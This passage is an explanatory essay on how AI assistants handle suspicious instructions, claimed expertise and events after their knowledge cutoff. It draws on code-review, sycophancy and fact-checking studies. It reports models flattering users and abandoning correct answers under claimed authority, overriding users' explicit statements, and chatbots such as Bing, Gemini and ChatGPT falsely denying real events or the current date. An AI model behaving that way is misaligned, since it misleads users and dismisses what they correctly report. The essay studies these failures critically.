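|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

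The newer models do better than GPT-4o, though Guo and Wolfe expected some of the improvement because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. They also caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases occur in real use. The model that did the grading got the highest score. That doesn't prove it favoured its own replies, and the researchers checked their grading notes against human judgments of sample answers, but graders from other companies would make the ranking more convincing. *SpecEval*, an outside audit method from 2025, also uses models as judges. Its premise is that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own model does the judging, so passing such a test is a minimum standard.

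These percentages don't measure how well a model flags mistakes. The 596 prompts cover 225 areas, an average of between two and three per area. If three prompts tested the guideline on highlighting misalignments, a model that failed all of them would lose only about half a percentage point from its overall score. Guo and Wolfe compare the models by broad section of the Model Spec and give no separate result for flagging mistakes.

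Even a separate score for flagging mistakes would need a different kind of test. A model could pass every prompt that contains a mistake by objecting to everything, or every prompt without one by never objecting. Researchers would therefore need matched pairs of prompts, such as one with the wrong weekday and one with the right weekday, and would have to count missed errors and false alarms separately. They would also need some prompts with intentional oddities, like the teacher's proofreading exercise, to test whether the model can recognize them as intentional.

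The prompts are also simple, everyday text conversations. Guo and Wolfe left out agentic settings, which OpenAI measures internally with other tests. So the published figures don't cover cases where an assistant is about to send an email or delete a file, which are the cases where OpenAI's rules most clearly require it to stop and ask.

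## Telling a mistake from a deliberate choice

An instruction can look wrong to an assistant for three reasons. The principal may be mistaken. The principal may have chosen the instruction deliberately, as when a teacher wants a wrong date for a proofreading exercise. Or the assistant may be mistaken, because it has a fact wrong or lacks context that would explain the request. A warning helps only if the principal is mistaken.

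The words alone often fit more than one explanation. William Spooner, an Oxford clergyman, became famous for swapping the sounds of words, as in "You have tasted the whole worm" for "You have wasted the whole term". *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) uses the line as an example of a slip, but adds in a footnote that Spooner probably planned many of his reversals. A listener could not have told from the sentence alone whether he had misspoken or was joking.

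### Which errors leave a trace

Norman defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) uses coffee-making to illustrate a broader classification by the psychologist James Reason. Someone who absent-mindedly pours milk into the coffee machine instead of water has made a slip. Someone who forgets to make the coffee has had a lapse. Someone who boils the water before putting it in the machine has made what Reason calls a mistake, because they did what they planned but the plan was wrong. Since "mistake" usually covers all three, "planning mistake" is a clearer name for the last one.

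Norman argues that to catch an error, a person has to notice a discrepancy between what they intended and what they did. If someone means to make coffee but makes tea, an onlooker just sees a person making tea. An assistant is in the onlooker's position, so it can catch a slip only if the user's intention also shows somewhere else in the request. "Tuesday 14 March" identifies the day by both weekday and number, so a slip in either one would make the two conflict. If the user writes only "14 March" but meant the 15th, nothing in the request reveals the slip.

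Omissions are especially hard to detect. Norman points out that when someone forgets both an action and the intention behind it, there is little to alert them or anyone watching. For example, a user who leaves the "not" out of "do not copy in the client" has written a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning.

With a planning mistake, the words match the intention, so the user can reread the request and find nothing wrong. The error shows only when the request is checked against outside facts or the plan fails. An outsider who knows those facts is more likely to notice it, and Blavier and colleagues cite research in which outsiders detected planning mistakes more easily than slips. An assistant should therefore be most useful when a user's belief or plan is wrong, provided it knows the subject and the goal. For a suspected slip, showing the user their own words may be enough, since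 only the user can compare them with what they meant.

### Most suspicious instructions may be fine

An assistant can catch most mistakes and still be wrong about most of the instructions it suspects. Take 1,000 instructions, with invented but plausible numbers:

| Kind of instruction | Number | Share that looks wrong to the assistant | Number that looks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 50 | 80% | 40 |
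| Deliberate departure | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Ordinary and correct | 850 | 2% | 17 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 97 |

Of the 97 instructions the assistant suspects (40 + 40 + 17), 40 are real mistakes, so a suspicious instruction has about a 41% chance of being a mistake. The assistant also misses 10 mistakes. If it silently corrected every instruction it suspected, it would spoil 57 sound ones to repair at most 40. If it flagged all 97, and each flag took 20 seconds to read, users would spend about 49 seconds reading for every mistake it found.

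The 50 depends on the users and their work, and would be higher for people who are tired or new to a subject. The 80% depends on what the assistant knows and on how many of the errors show signs of being errors. The 100 depends on the kind of task, since novelists and software testers often write odd things on purpose. The 40% depends on how much of the user's situation the assistant can see. The 2% is the assistant's own error rate on the remaining 850 requests, which have nothing unusual about them, and it rises when the assistant's knowledge is out of date.

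Catching every mistake would help less than getting better at recognising deliberate departures. If the assistant caught all 50 mistakes, 50 of its 107 suspicions would be right, or 47%. If instead only 10% of deliberate departures looked wrong to it, 40 of 67 would be right, or 60%. The 2% false-alarm rate on ordinary instructions matters because there are so many of them. At 5%, only a third of the assistant's suspicions would be right. The figure also depends on how often users make mistakes. If they made half as many, it would drop to 26% without any change in the assistant.

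### How developers reply to AI reviewers

Programmers' replies to AI code reviewers give some idea of how often an apparent mistake is a deliberate choice. In code review, someone checks a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the project. AI tools now write many of the review comments, and developers sometimes explain why they reject one.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments by three AI tools (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) from 341 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers had marked 71% of the comments as resolved. Of the remaining 15,652, only 1,056 had any reply, and 655 had one from the developer who wrote the code. The researchers sampled 470 of these 655 and sorted them by hand into categories based on the replies. Two researchers coded the sample separately and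 agreed closely (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

| What happened in the discussion | Number |
|---|---|
| Developer accepted the comment after all | 114 |
| Intentional design decision | 112 |
| Incorrect suggestion | 67 |
| Developer challenged the comment | 39 |
| Needed further discussion | 36 |
| Developer passed the work to a person or an AI tool | 31 |
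| Developer put the change off | 25 |
| Acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| Tool missed an existing fix | 12 |
| Developer dismissed the comment as low-value | 11 |
| Fitted no category | 4 |

In 131 discussions, developers said they had meant what they wrote, and in 79 they said the tool was wrong, if the trade-offs count as deliberate choices and the missed fixes as errors by the tool. Core developers, the most active fifth in each project, wrote 81 of the 112 replies about intentional design (72%). Cynthia and colleagues wrongly say in their summary that core developers rejected over 72% of comments for that reason. Core developers gave that reason in 81 of their 284 discussions (29%), compared with 31 of 186 (17%) for everyone else.

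The balance was different in a larger study of another tool, CodeRabbit. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang et al., 2026) examined 31,073 comments that had received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and started a discussion about the rest. Of the 17,500 rejected comments, 43.3% were false positives, meaning that the problem didn't exist, and 4.7% were redundant. Developers rejected 23.7% because of intended trade-offs and 18.3% because of personal preferences. So the rejected comments were wrong or redundant slightly more often than they conflicted with a deliberate choice. The researchers labelled 297 comments and had a language model, GPT-5.1, label the rest, after checking that its labels agreed reasonably well with theirs (a kappa of 0.74).

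The two studies cover different tools and sort the replies differently, so they don't establish which explanation is more common. But in both, the ratio of the tool's own errors to deliberate choices was higher than in the worked example, which had 17 errors and 40 deliberate choices. The example may therefore understate how often the assistant is wrong.

In one of Lin and colleagues' cases, CodeRabbit warned that some code would keep loading new pages forever. The developer replied that the server decides whether there is a next page, so the loop would end. The warning was mistaken because the code the tool was analyzing did not include the part that ends the loop.

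Between September 2023 and September 2025, developers rejected a shrinking share of CodeRabbit's comments. Among those rejections, the share involving invalid suggestions fell and the share involving intended trade-offs rose. Lin and colleagues conclude that the tool was becoming more technically proficient but remained poor at adapting to what developers intend. Because developers rejected a smaller share of comments overall, however, CodeRabbit may have flagged deliberate choices about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

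### What the rejections leave out

We can learn little from these figures about the comments that developers accepted. Acceptance doesn't prove that the original code was wrong. A developer may give up a sound choice because disputing a comment takes longer than making the change, or because they believe a false comment that is worded confidently. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers resolved 75.5% of comments that came with a ready-made code change and about 65% of those without one. The comments with ready-made changes may have been better, but they were also easier to accept. The researchers acknowledge that developers sometimes resolve comments that weren't useful and leave useful ones open.

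The rejections with replies are also a small and unusual sample. CodeRabbit had written 332,693 comments in the projects Lin and colleagues chose, and more than 90% of them got no reply. Developers may be more likely to answer a comment that annoys them than one that is just unhelpful. The 112 in 470, about a quarter, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all AI review comments that object to something deliberate.

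The replies are only the developers' own accounts, and some people will call a choice intentional after somebody criticises it, even though they never thought about it. Neither study counted the errors that the tools failed to mention, so we can't get the 50 or the 80% in the calculation from either one.

### Cues that separate the explanations

An assistant can do better than the average 41% by looking at the details of the particular case. A cue is useful if it is more common under one explanation than under another. Suppose half of the 40 suspicious deliberate departures come with a stated reason, but only 2 of the 40 real mistakes do. Leaving aside the assistant's own errors, a suspicious instruction with a stated reason is ten times as likely to be deliberate as mistaken (20 to 2). Without one, it is nearly twice as likely to be a mistake (38 to 20).

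When an instruction contradicts the user's stated aim, that is good evidence of a mistake. If a user wants the team to prepare for a meeting but schedules the announcement for the day after it, the date is most likely an error, unless the assistant has misunderstood the aim.

Repetition is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than it seems. It makes a typing error less likely, because few people mistype a word the same way five times. But someone with a false belief will consistently repeat the resulting mistake, and even slips can persist. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window" instead. The confused passenger asked several times what to do, and each time the driver asked for the window again. According to Norman, the driver checked only that the word came out properly, not that it was the right word.

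In another of Norman's examples, a speaker says "badminton" when he means table tennis. His companion says "What?" and he repeats the word. He notices the mistake only when she says "Badminton?" back to him. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they suggest that an assistant should name the doubtful detail rather than just ask whether the user is sure.

An instruction that looks mistaken may follow a project convention the assistant doesn't know about. If forty other files use the same strange date format, it is probably a house rule, though someone may have copied one error into all of them. Signs of haste make a slip more likely, but they are weaker evidence of a false belief, which people also hold when they have plenty of time. The absence of a stated reason is also less informative when the user is in a hurry, because people in a hurry often don't explain themselves. The user's expertise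 is also a cue, though claimed expertise is harder to interpret than expertise the user has shown.

The clearest sign of a deliberate choice is a statement that the odd detail is intended, but language models have sometimes overridden even that. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on well-known puzzles and mathematics problems, altered so that the usual solution no longer applied. One version included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model took the statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In a puzzle about a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, a model changed the condition to "temporarily infertile", which turned the puzzle back into a famous problem about a growing rabbit population.

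Jang and colleagues made every change on purpose, so their test favours a model that never suspects a typo. In ordinary use, someone who gets a famous puzzle slightly wrong has often just misremembered it. But a whole sentence ruling out the Tower of Hanoi is very unlikely to be an accident. The models in the test, such as OpenAI's o3, are more than a year old, so newer ones may handle these cases better.

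### Four cases

Suppose a user asks an assistant to lay out a haiku for printing, and its lines have four, seven and five syllables. If the user is entering it in a contest that requires five, seven and five, the mismatch is worth flagging because it conflicts with their own aim. If it belongs to a collection in which none of the poems keep the count, the poet is clearly writing free-form haiku. The assistant may also have miscounted, since "fire" has one syllable for some speakers and two for others.

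Whether an odd unit is a mistake depends more on convention. A user who asks for one distance in furlongs, in a report that otherwise uses kilometres, probably chose the unit deliberately if the distance is the length of a horse race, because British racing uses furlongs. But if the user also wants the column of distances added up, the total will be meaningless because it mixes units, even if they chose furlongs deliberately. The assistant should point this out without suggesting that furlongs are wrong.

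The cues can mislead an assistant when an algorithm is slow on purpose. Websites scramble the passwords they store, and programmers choose a slow scrambling method so that anyone who steals the file needs much longer to guess each password. A user who wants a faster sign-in page might tell the assistant to keep the company's existing password function, which takes most of the loading time. This instruction looks like a mistake because it contradicts the user's stated aim and the user gives no reason for it. If the assistant substituted a faster function, the page would load sooner, but every stolen password would be easier to crack. Here, the function's name and its other uses in the project are better evidence than the user's aim.

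A disabled safety check is the most difficult case, because a choice can be both deliberate and mistaken. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the first flight of a European rocket, which broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The guidance software converted numbers from one format to another, which could fail if a number was too large. Engineers identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%.

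Several of the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave three of the seven variables unprotected, reasoning that their values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about one variable. On the new rocket's path its value grew too large, the conversion failed, and the guidance computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The Inquiry Board found no reference to a justification in the source code, so an outside reviewer could easily have missed the assumption and might have guessed that somebody forgot the three variables. From a one-line note giving the reason, a reviewer would have learned that the omission was deliberate and what to check.

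### Wording that leaves the explanation open

An assistant that can't tell which explanation is right can word its flag to fit all of them. CodeRabbit once commented that a developer's repeated checks were fine and offered a shorter version "if desired". The developer replied that the existing code was readable and kept it. For the email, the assistant could write: "14 March 2029 is a Wednesday by my calendar. If the mismatch is intended, ignore this." A user who made a mistake can correct the date, and a teacher preparing an exercise can move on without explaining the mismatch. Because the flag mentions the calendar, the user knows what to check if the assistant is wrong.

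This works less well when silence is dangerous. "Ignore this" suits a draft, but an assistant about to delete files needs an answer.

An assistant that asks only whether something is intended can also end the discussion too early. If a reviewer had asked the Ariane engineers whether they meant to leave three variables unprotected, they could truthfully have said yes. It would have been better to ask whether anyone had checked those variables against the new rocket's trajectory. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had.

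## How much a claim of expertise should count

A user who writes "I am a cardiologist" gives an assistant a reason to read the rest of the message differently. Suppose the user then asks the assistant to draft a prescription for 1.25 mg of digoxin, a heart drug. The usual daily dose is 0.125 to 0.25 mg, so the decimal point may be in the wrong place. But doctors sometimes give more than a milligram over the first day (a loading dose) so that the drug works sooner.

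A cardiologist is less likely than most people to be wrong about digoxin, and more likely to depart from the usual dose on purpose, because they know when it doesn't apply. They also need only a very short warning, such as "1.25 mg is ten times the usual low daily dose. Is this a loading dose?" A patient would also need to hear what a loading dose is and how dangerous an overdose can be.

A user's expertise doesn't make a false statement true. If a cardiologist says that the liver clears most of the digoxin from the body, the assistant should say that the kidneys do. The cardiologist's authority to decide the prescription doesn't settle how the body clears the drug. Their expertise in heart drugs is real, but it is only a reason for the assistant to check its own answer carefully.

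### The same calculation for an expert

In the earlier calculation for 1,000 instructions from ordinary users, a suspicious instruction had about a 41% chance of being a mistake. An expert makes fewer mistakes and more deliberate departures. The numbers below are again invented, and the assistant is as good at spotting each kind of instruction as before.

| Kind of instruction | Number | Share that looks wrong to the assistant | Number that looks wrong |
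|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Deliberate departure | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Ordinary and correct | 740 | 2% | about 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | | about 123 |

Only 8 of the 123 suspicious instructions, about 7%, are real mistakes. If the assistant silently corrected all 123, it would spoil about 115 sound instructions to repair at most 8.

Flagging is much less of a burden than correcting, so 7% can still be enough to justify a flag. The assistant raises about 15 flags for each mistake it finds (123 ÷ 8), so a flag is worth raising if the harm it could prevent is more than about 15 times the effort of reading it. For an ordinary user, the assistant raised about 2.4 flags per mistake (97 ÷ 40). At 20 seconds a flag, the expert spends about five minutes reading for every mistake found. Five minutes is too long to spend catching a misspelled word in a private note, but it is well worth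 spending to catch a tenfold overdose.

If the expert needs only five seconds to read a terse flag, the reading time drops to about 77 seconds per real mistake. So the assistant can partly make up for its many false alarms by being brief. The calculation assumes that the expert reads the fifteenth flag as carefully as the first and corrects every real mistake the assistant points out.

### Unverifiable claims, other fields and slips

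Anyone can claim to be a cardiologist. Suppose only half of the people who do are telling the truth, and the rest are like ordinary users. Out of 1,000 instructions from this mixed group, about 110 would look suspicious, and 24 of those, or 22%, would be mistakes. That is much higher than 7%, and the assistant usually can't know what share of these claims are true.

The assistant can look for better evidence of expertise than the user's claim. For example, a hospital's system prompt may state that only clinical staff can log in. A user who mentions the patient's kidney function has shown some relevant knowledge, though people can copy that sort of detail from a website. In most cases the assistant doesn't need to decide whether to believe the user, because it can question a dose without questioning the user's credentials. If it isn't sure that the user is a doctor, it can add a sentence explaining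 the danger, which a real cardiologist can read in a few seconds.

Expertise also has limits. For a question about tax, a cardiologist is an ordinary user, so the 41% is the better starting point. The limits are less obvious within medicine, where a cardiologist who treats adults may rarely prescribe for infants. A patient with no medical training is usually the best source on whether they took their tablet this morning.

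Experts make slips too. A cardiologist who knows the right dose can still misplace the decimal point when typing it. If experts have fewer false beliefs than other people but mistype about as often, slips will make up a larger share of their mistakes. So the most useful warning for an expert is often one that just shows them the number they typed.

### A professor, a student and a false statement

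Models treat people who claim expertise differently, but not always in ways that help them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers made 2,685 false statements across the five languages by completing multiple-choice exam questions with wrong answers. They put each statement to the models in three kinds of request: one asked whether it was true, one came from a student preparing for an exam who wanted search terms or study resources on it, and one came from a professor of the subject who wanted academic papers on it.

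The student sometimes attributed the statement to a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet, and the professor sometimes attributed it to their own research, a colleague, a friend or the internet. The models tended to push back less on these requests than when asked directly whether the statement was true, although the difference was small for two Qwen models. Of the replies to the student and the professor, 65.3% contained some pushback. The models pushed back less on statements attributed to a textbook than on statements attributed to a friend.

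A model can reasonably trust a claim from a textbook more than one from a friend. But if a student cites a textbook for a statement the model can tell is false, either the textbook is wrong or the student has misread it, and the student would want to know in both cases.

When the models pushed back, they seemed to give the student an explicit refutation more often than the professor. The reverse would be better if experts can make more use of a blunt correction. However, the professor asked for papers and the student asked for search terms, and a model may correct people less when it is listing papers, whoever is asking. The comparison between sources is better evidence because the request stays the same.

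Many of the corrections were also easy to miss. Of all the replies to the student and the professor, 29.4% mixed pushback with affirmation, such as praise for the statement or a remark that it was partly right. These made up about 45% of the replies that pushed back. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. Most models tended to put the affirmation first, so a professor skimming for paper titles might read that their claim was insightful and stop before the correction.

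### Physicians, nurses and medical students

In the largest experiment on medical credentials, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026, *Why LLMs Give In*) had a simulated user make false claims to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The experiment used 500 medical questions, each paired with a false claim that a licensed physician had checked. The user claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. The researchers also varied whether the user cited invented evidence, whether the false claim came with the question or after the model had answered correctly, and whether the system prompt contained the right answer. With repetitions, this came to 1.2 million trials.

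| Claimed role | Models gave in when the claim came with the question | Models gave in when the claim came after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| Nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| Medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| Physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |

After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues estimated that the odds of a model abandoning a correct answer were 2.62 times as high for someone claiming to be a physician as for a layperson. Claiming to be a nurse raised the odds by only 23%, while claiming to be a medical student more than doubled them (2.19 times the layperson's). If the models were weighing expertise, it is strange that a student had more influence than a qualified nurse.

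Even with the verified answer in the system prompt, the models abandoned a correct answer in 6.30% of trials, compared with 7.80% without it. A credential might justify rechecking a remembered fact, but it is a poor reason to reject an answer that has already been verified.

In some smaller models, a physician's opinion had a far larger effect. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models questions from medical licensing exams, each with a hint that someone, ranging from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician, favoured a particular wrong answer. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint cut their accuracy to 15%, 29% and 34%. The same hint from the first-year student had almost no effect. These models had eight or nine billion parameters, which is small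 by current standards. They also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't raise a doubt and leave the decision to the user.

### Credentials that made little difference

Other experiments found that a user's claimed expertise hardly affected how often models agreed with incorrect opinions. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models did so 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model.

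*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions with short, definite answers. The user suggested a right or wrong answer and claimed to be an expert in the field, an expert in a different field, or not an expert. Average accuracy differed by at most two percentage points across the three conditions, so the models gave hardly any extra weight to claimed expertise, even when it was in the relevant field.

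These results conflict with the medical ones less than they seem to. Seo and colleagues always put the user's opinion in the same message as the question. When Ping and colleagues did that, the odds of a model giving in were 1.83 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, but the difference in how often it gave in was only 0.9 percentage points. The larger gap, about four percentage points, appeared when the user challenged an answer the model had already given.

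In tests by Seo and colleagues, the user's confidence had more influence than their credentials. "I am very sure" had more effect than "I am not very sure", especially when the user was right. Confidence can be evidence, since people are usually surer of a fact they have just checked. But people can be sure of things they have never checked, and claiming to be sure is even easier than claiming a medical degree. An assistant should give more weight to a user who says how they know.

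The researchers also varied the stakes by having the user say either that the reply was for a very important project or that they were just curious. Average accuracy changed by no more than four points. This is a little discouraging, because the calculation for experts depends on the assistant raising more flags when a mistake would be serious. However, the models could answer only with a word or phrase, and they might have added a warning if they had been free to.

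### When the model is unsure

How much an expert's word should count also depends on how sure the assistant is. If it knows the usual digoxin dose well, a cardiologist's disagreement should change its view only a little. If it is partly guessing about a rare drug, the cardiologist is probably the better source.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty by asking seven models each multiple-choice question up to 100 times and seeing how much their answers varied. They then suggested a new option, which was always wrong, and let the models switch. On questions about medical diagnosis, the models switched 29.0% of the time on average when their earlier answers had all agreed, and 39.6% of the time when they hadn't.

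The researchers presented the new option neutrally, as the user's own opinion, or as the view of an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Attributing it to an authority generally made the models switch to it more often. On the economics questions, this happened with three of the models even when they had been certain. With GPT-5.4, authority mattered mainly when the model had been unsure, which is closer to how a sensible adviser would treat an expert.

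Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for physicians should stay open to correction, while a diagnostic tool for patients should be less willing to change its answer. This makes sense for medical facts but would be bad advice for the patient's own symptoms, which the patient knows better than the tool or the physician.

### Whether the deference was warranted

Almost none of these experiments can show how much deference is too much. In the medical ones, every claim was false, so a model that ignored credentials would have scored best. In practice, cardiologists are right about hearts more often than other people, and an assistant that ignored this would raise more false alarms. Seo and colleagues did include correct opinions, but their experts were right no more often than their non-experts. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) points out that earlier medical studies also didn't vary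 how wrong the user's belief was. An assistant should need a better reason to accept a tenfold dose than a dose slightly above the usual range.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) come closest to testing whether deference is warranted. They argue that we should judge a model's change of mind by the evidence it had at the time, not by whether the new answer was correct, because it can be reasonable to believe a reliable source that turns out to be wrong. They gave four frontier models a wrong answer from a source and stated how often that source had been right before. The models adopted the answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher.

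In a further test, half of the suggested answers correctly answered questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98% respectively. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it barely distinguished between a user's unsupported claim and a trustworthy source. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to be sycophantic towards the user, the models also became less willing to learn from the other sources.

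The researchers didn't vary the user's own credentials. To test the effect of credentials, a study could tell a model how often cardiologists and laypeople had been right about similar questions, then check whether its willingness to change its answer followed those rates. The study should also give the model options besides keeping or abandoning its answer. For example, an assistant that doubts the digoxin dose can draft the prescription as the cardiologist asked and put its question about the loading dose above the draft.

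## When the assistant's knowledge is out of date

Almost any user, expert or not, may know more than an assistant about last week's news. Suppose a user asks for a client letter that mentions a merger announced on Monday. An assistant trained before the announcement would have no record of the merger and might reply that it never took place. The user would then have to prove that it did.

### Where a model's knowledge stops

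Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, but the model's knowledge becomes sparse before that date. People go on writing about an event for years, so training text that runs up to December contains only the first few weeks of writing about events in November. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall notable world events, found that accuracy dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, around and after the tested models' cutoffs. Most of the models also refused more often to answer questions about those events.

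A model's reported cutoff date can be badly wrong for a particular subject. *Dated Data* (2024) gives the example of someone who takes tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff in 2023, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022. The paper traces such gaps partly to collections of web pages that contain much older material than their dates suggest.

A model's own account of what it knows is no more reliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on facts from successive quarters. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. A model may also know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff while denying that it does, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

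Models also tend to place the present close to the end of their training data, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They asked models for the year directly and gave them fragments such as "In 2021 there" to see whether they continued with "was" or "will". In models trained to follow instructions, both methods put the present within a year of the end of their training data. But developers release a model some time after that, and people may then use it for years.

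### From "no record" to "it didn't happen"

A model that denies a real event because it has never come across it is in effect reasoning like this:

1. I have no record of this event.
2. If it had happened, I would have a record of it.
3. So it did not happen.

When an assistant has no record of a major event that supposedly happened well before its training cutoff, it can reasonably conclude that the event didn't happen. If a user mentions an earthquake that destroyed Paris in 1995, the lack of any record is excellent evidence that there was no such earthquake. This reasoning fails for events after the cutoff, because the assistant would have no record of them even if they had happened.

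In a hypothetical set of 1,000 statements by users about major news, 900 are true and 100 are made up. The model has no record of any made-up event, and it denies every event it has no record of.

| When the event is supposed to have happened | Share of real events on record | Real events denied | Made-up events denied | Share of denials that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well before the cutoff | 98% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
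| In the last months before it | 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| After it | 0% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The 90% in the last row is the share of statements that were true, because a missing record after the cutoff is not evidence either way. If users made up half of their statements, half of the model's denials would be wrong after the cutoff, compared with about 2% well before it.

A model that has the wrong year will treat an event too recent for its training data as if it were old enough to be well covered. It will then object with a confidence that would be justified if the year it assumes were correct. Minor events call for the same caution as recent ones, whatever their date, because a model may have no record of a village council's vote in 2015.

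Sometimes an assistant's training data contradict the user. If the disagreement is about who a country's finance minister is, the user may be right, because someone new may have taken office since the training text was written. Other facts, such as the weekday of 14 March 2029, can't change, so an assistant can rely on them however old its training data are.

### Bing, Gemini and the capture of Maduro

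In February 2023 a user asked the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine when the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes screenshots of the exchange. Bing replied that the film was due out on 16 December 2022, that this was in the future, and that the current date was 12 February 2023. It then insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone was faulty. When Fortune magazine showed Microsoft such replies, the company said the system might make mistakes during its preview period.

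The chatbot was part of a search engine, and the software developer Simon Willison notes that it gave the correct date when the user asked. It still reasoned as if the year were 2022. It never changed its answer in the published exchange, and the user's insistence made its replies ruder.

Google's Gemini 3 made a similar mistake in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model insisted that it was 2024 and suggested that Karpathy was trying to mislead it. The accounts rely on Karpathy's own posts. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news page, reports that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. MEXC is a weak source for an important detail, but its report fits the other accounts, in which the model accepted the date after a Google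 search. Even without a search, Gemini had good reason to believe him, because a model with training data up to 2024 should expect people to be using it in 2025.

The third case involved important real news. US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, early on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York, as The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported. Within hours, Wired asked several chatbots about it. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes the results. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen". Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary were probably misinformation.

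ChatGPT and Perplexity could both search the web. Wired called the errors expected behaviour for models with old training data, since the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff in September 2024. CJR's researchers disagreed, calling the failure a product defect and blaming the automatic systems that decide when a chatbot should search. When they put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and they thought it unlikely that OpenAI had retrained the model in two days. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so might have put less effort into it.

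CJR is probably right about the search, though two more days of news coverage may also have made the second test easier. But a failure to search explains only why ChatGPT lacked information about the capture. ChatGPT could have replied that its information ended in September 2024. Its answer of "that didn't happen" also depended on the faulty second step.

### How models judge true statements about recent events

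In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's pages on current events in 2024 and 2025, all about events after the cutoffs of the seven models they studied. They kept only claims that a model had wrongly judged false, then showed that model correct evidence and asked again.

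In a separate test on older claims, the models received false evidence. The table's last column covers claims that a model had judged correctly every time without evidence.

| Model | Recent true claims still rejected after correct evidence | Correct judgments kept after false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 75% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 40% |
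| DeepSeek-v3 | 43% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 51% |
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 30% |

Llama3-8B looks best in the first test because it accepted almost any claim, as the second test shows. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected about three-quarters of the true claims even when given the evidence, so searching would often not have helped. However, these are old models, and they had to label each claim true or false, with no option to answer "I don't know".

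Sun and colleagues discarded every claim that a model got right at first, so their figures measure only how hard it is to get a model to reverse a wrong denial. The first column is therefore also not the rate at which models wrongly correct people.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, asked GPT-4o-mini to answer as simulated American adults and rate 40 true and 240 invented claims about events after its knowledge cutoff. On a scale from 1 (not believable) to 7, the true claims averaged 4.03 and the invented ones 3.25. The model could tell them apart a little, perhaps from how plausible they sounded. For invented claims where it reported having no factual basis for its rating, the gap shrank from 0.77 to 0.28.

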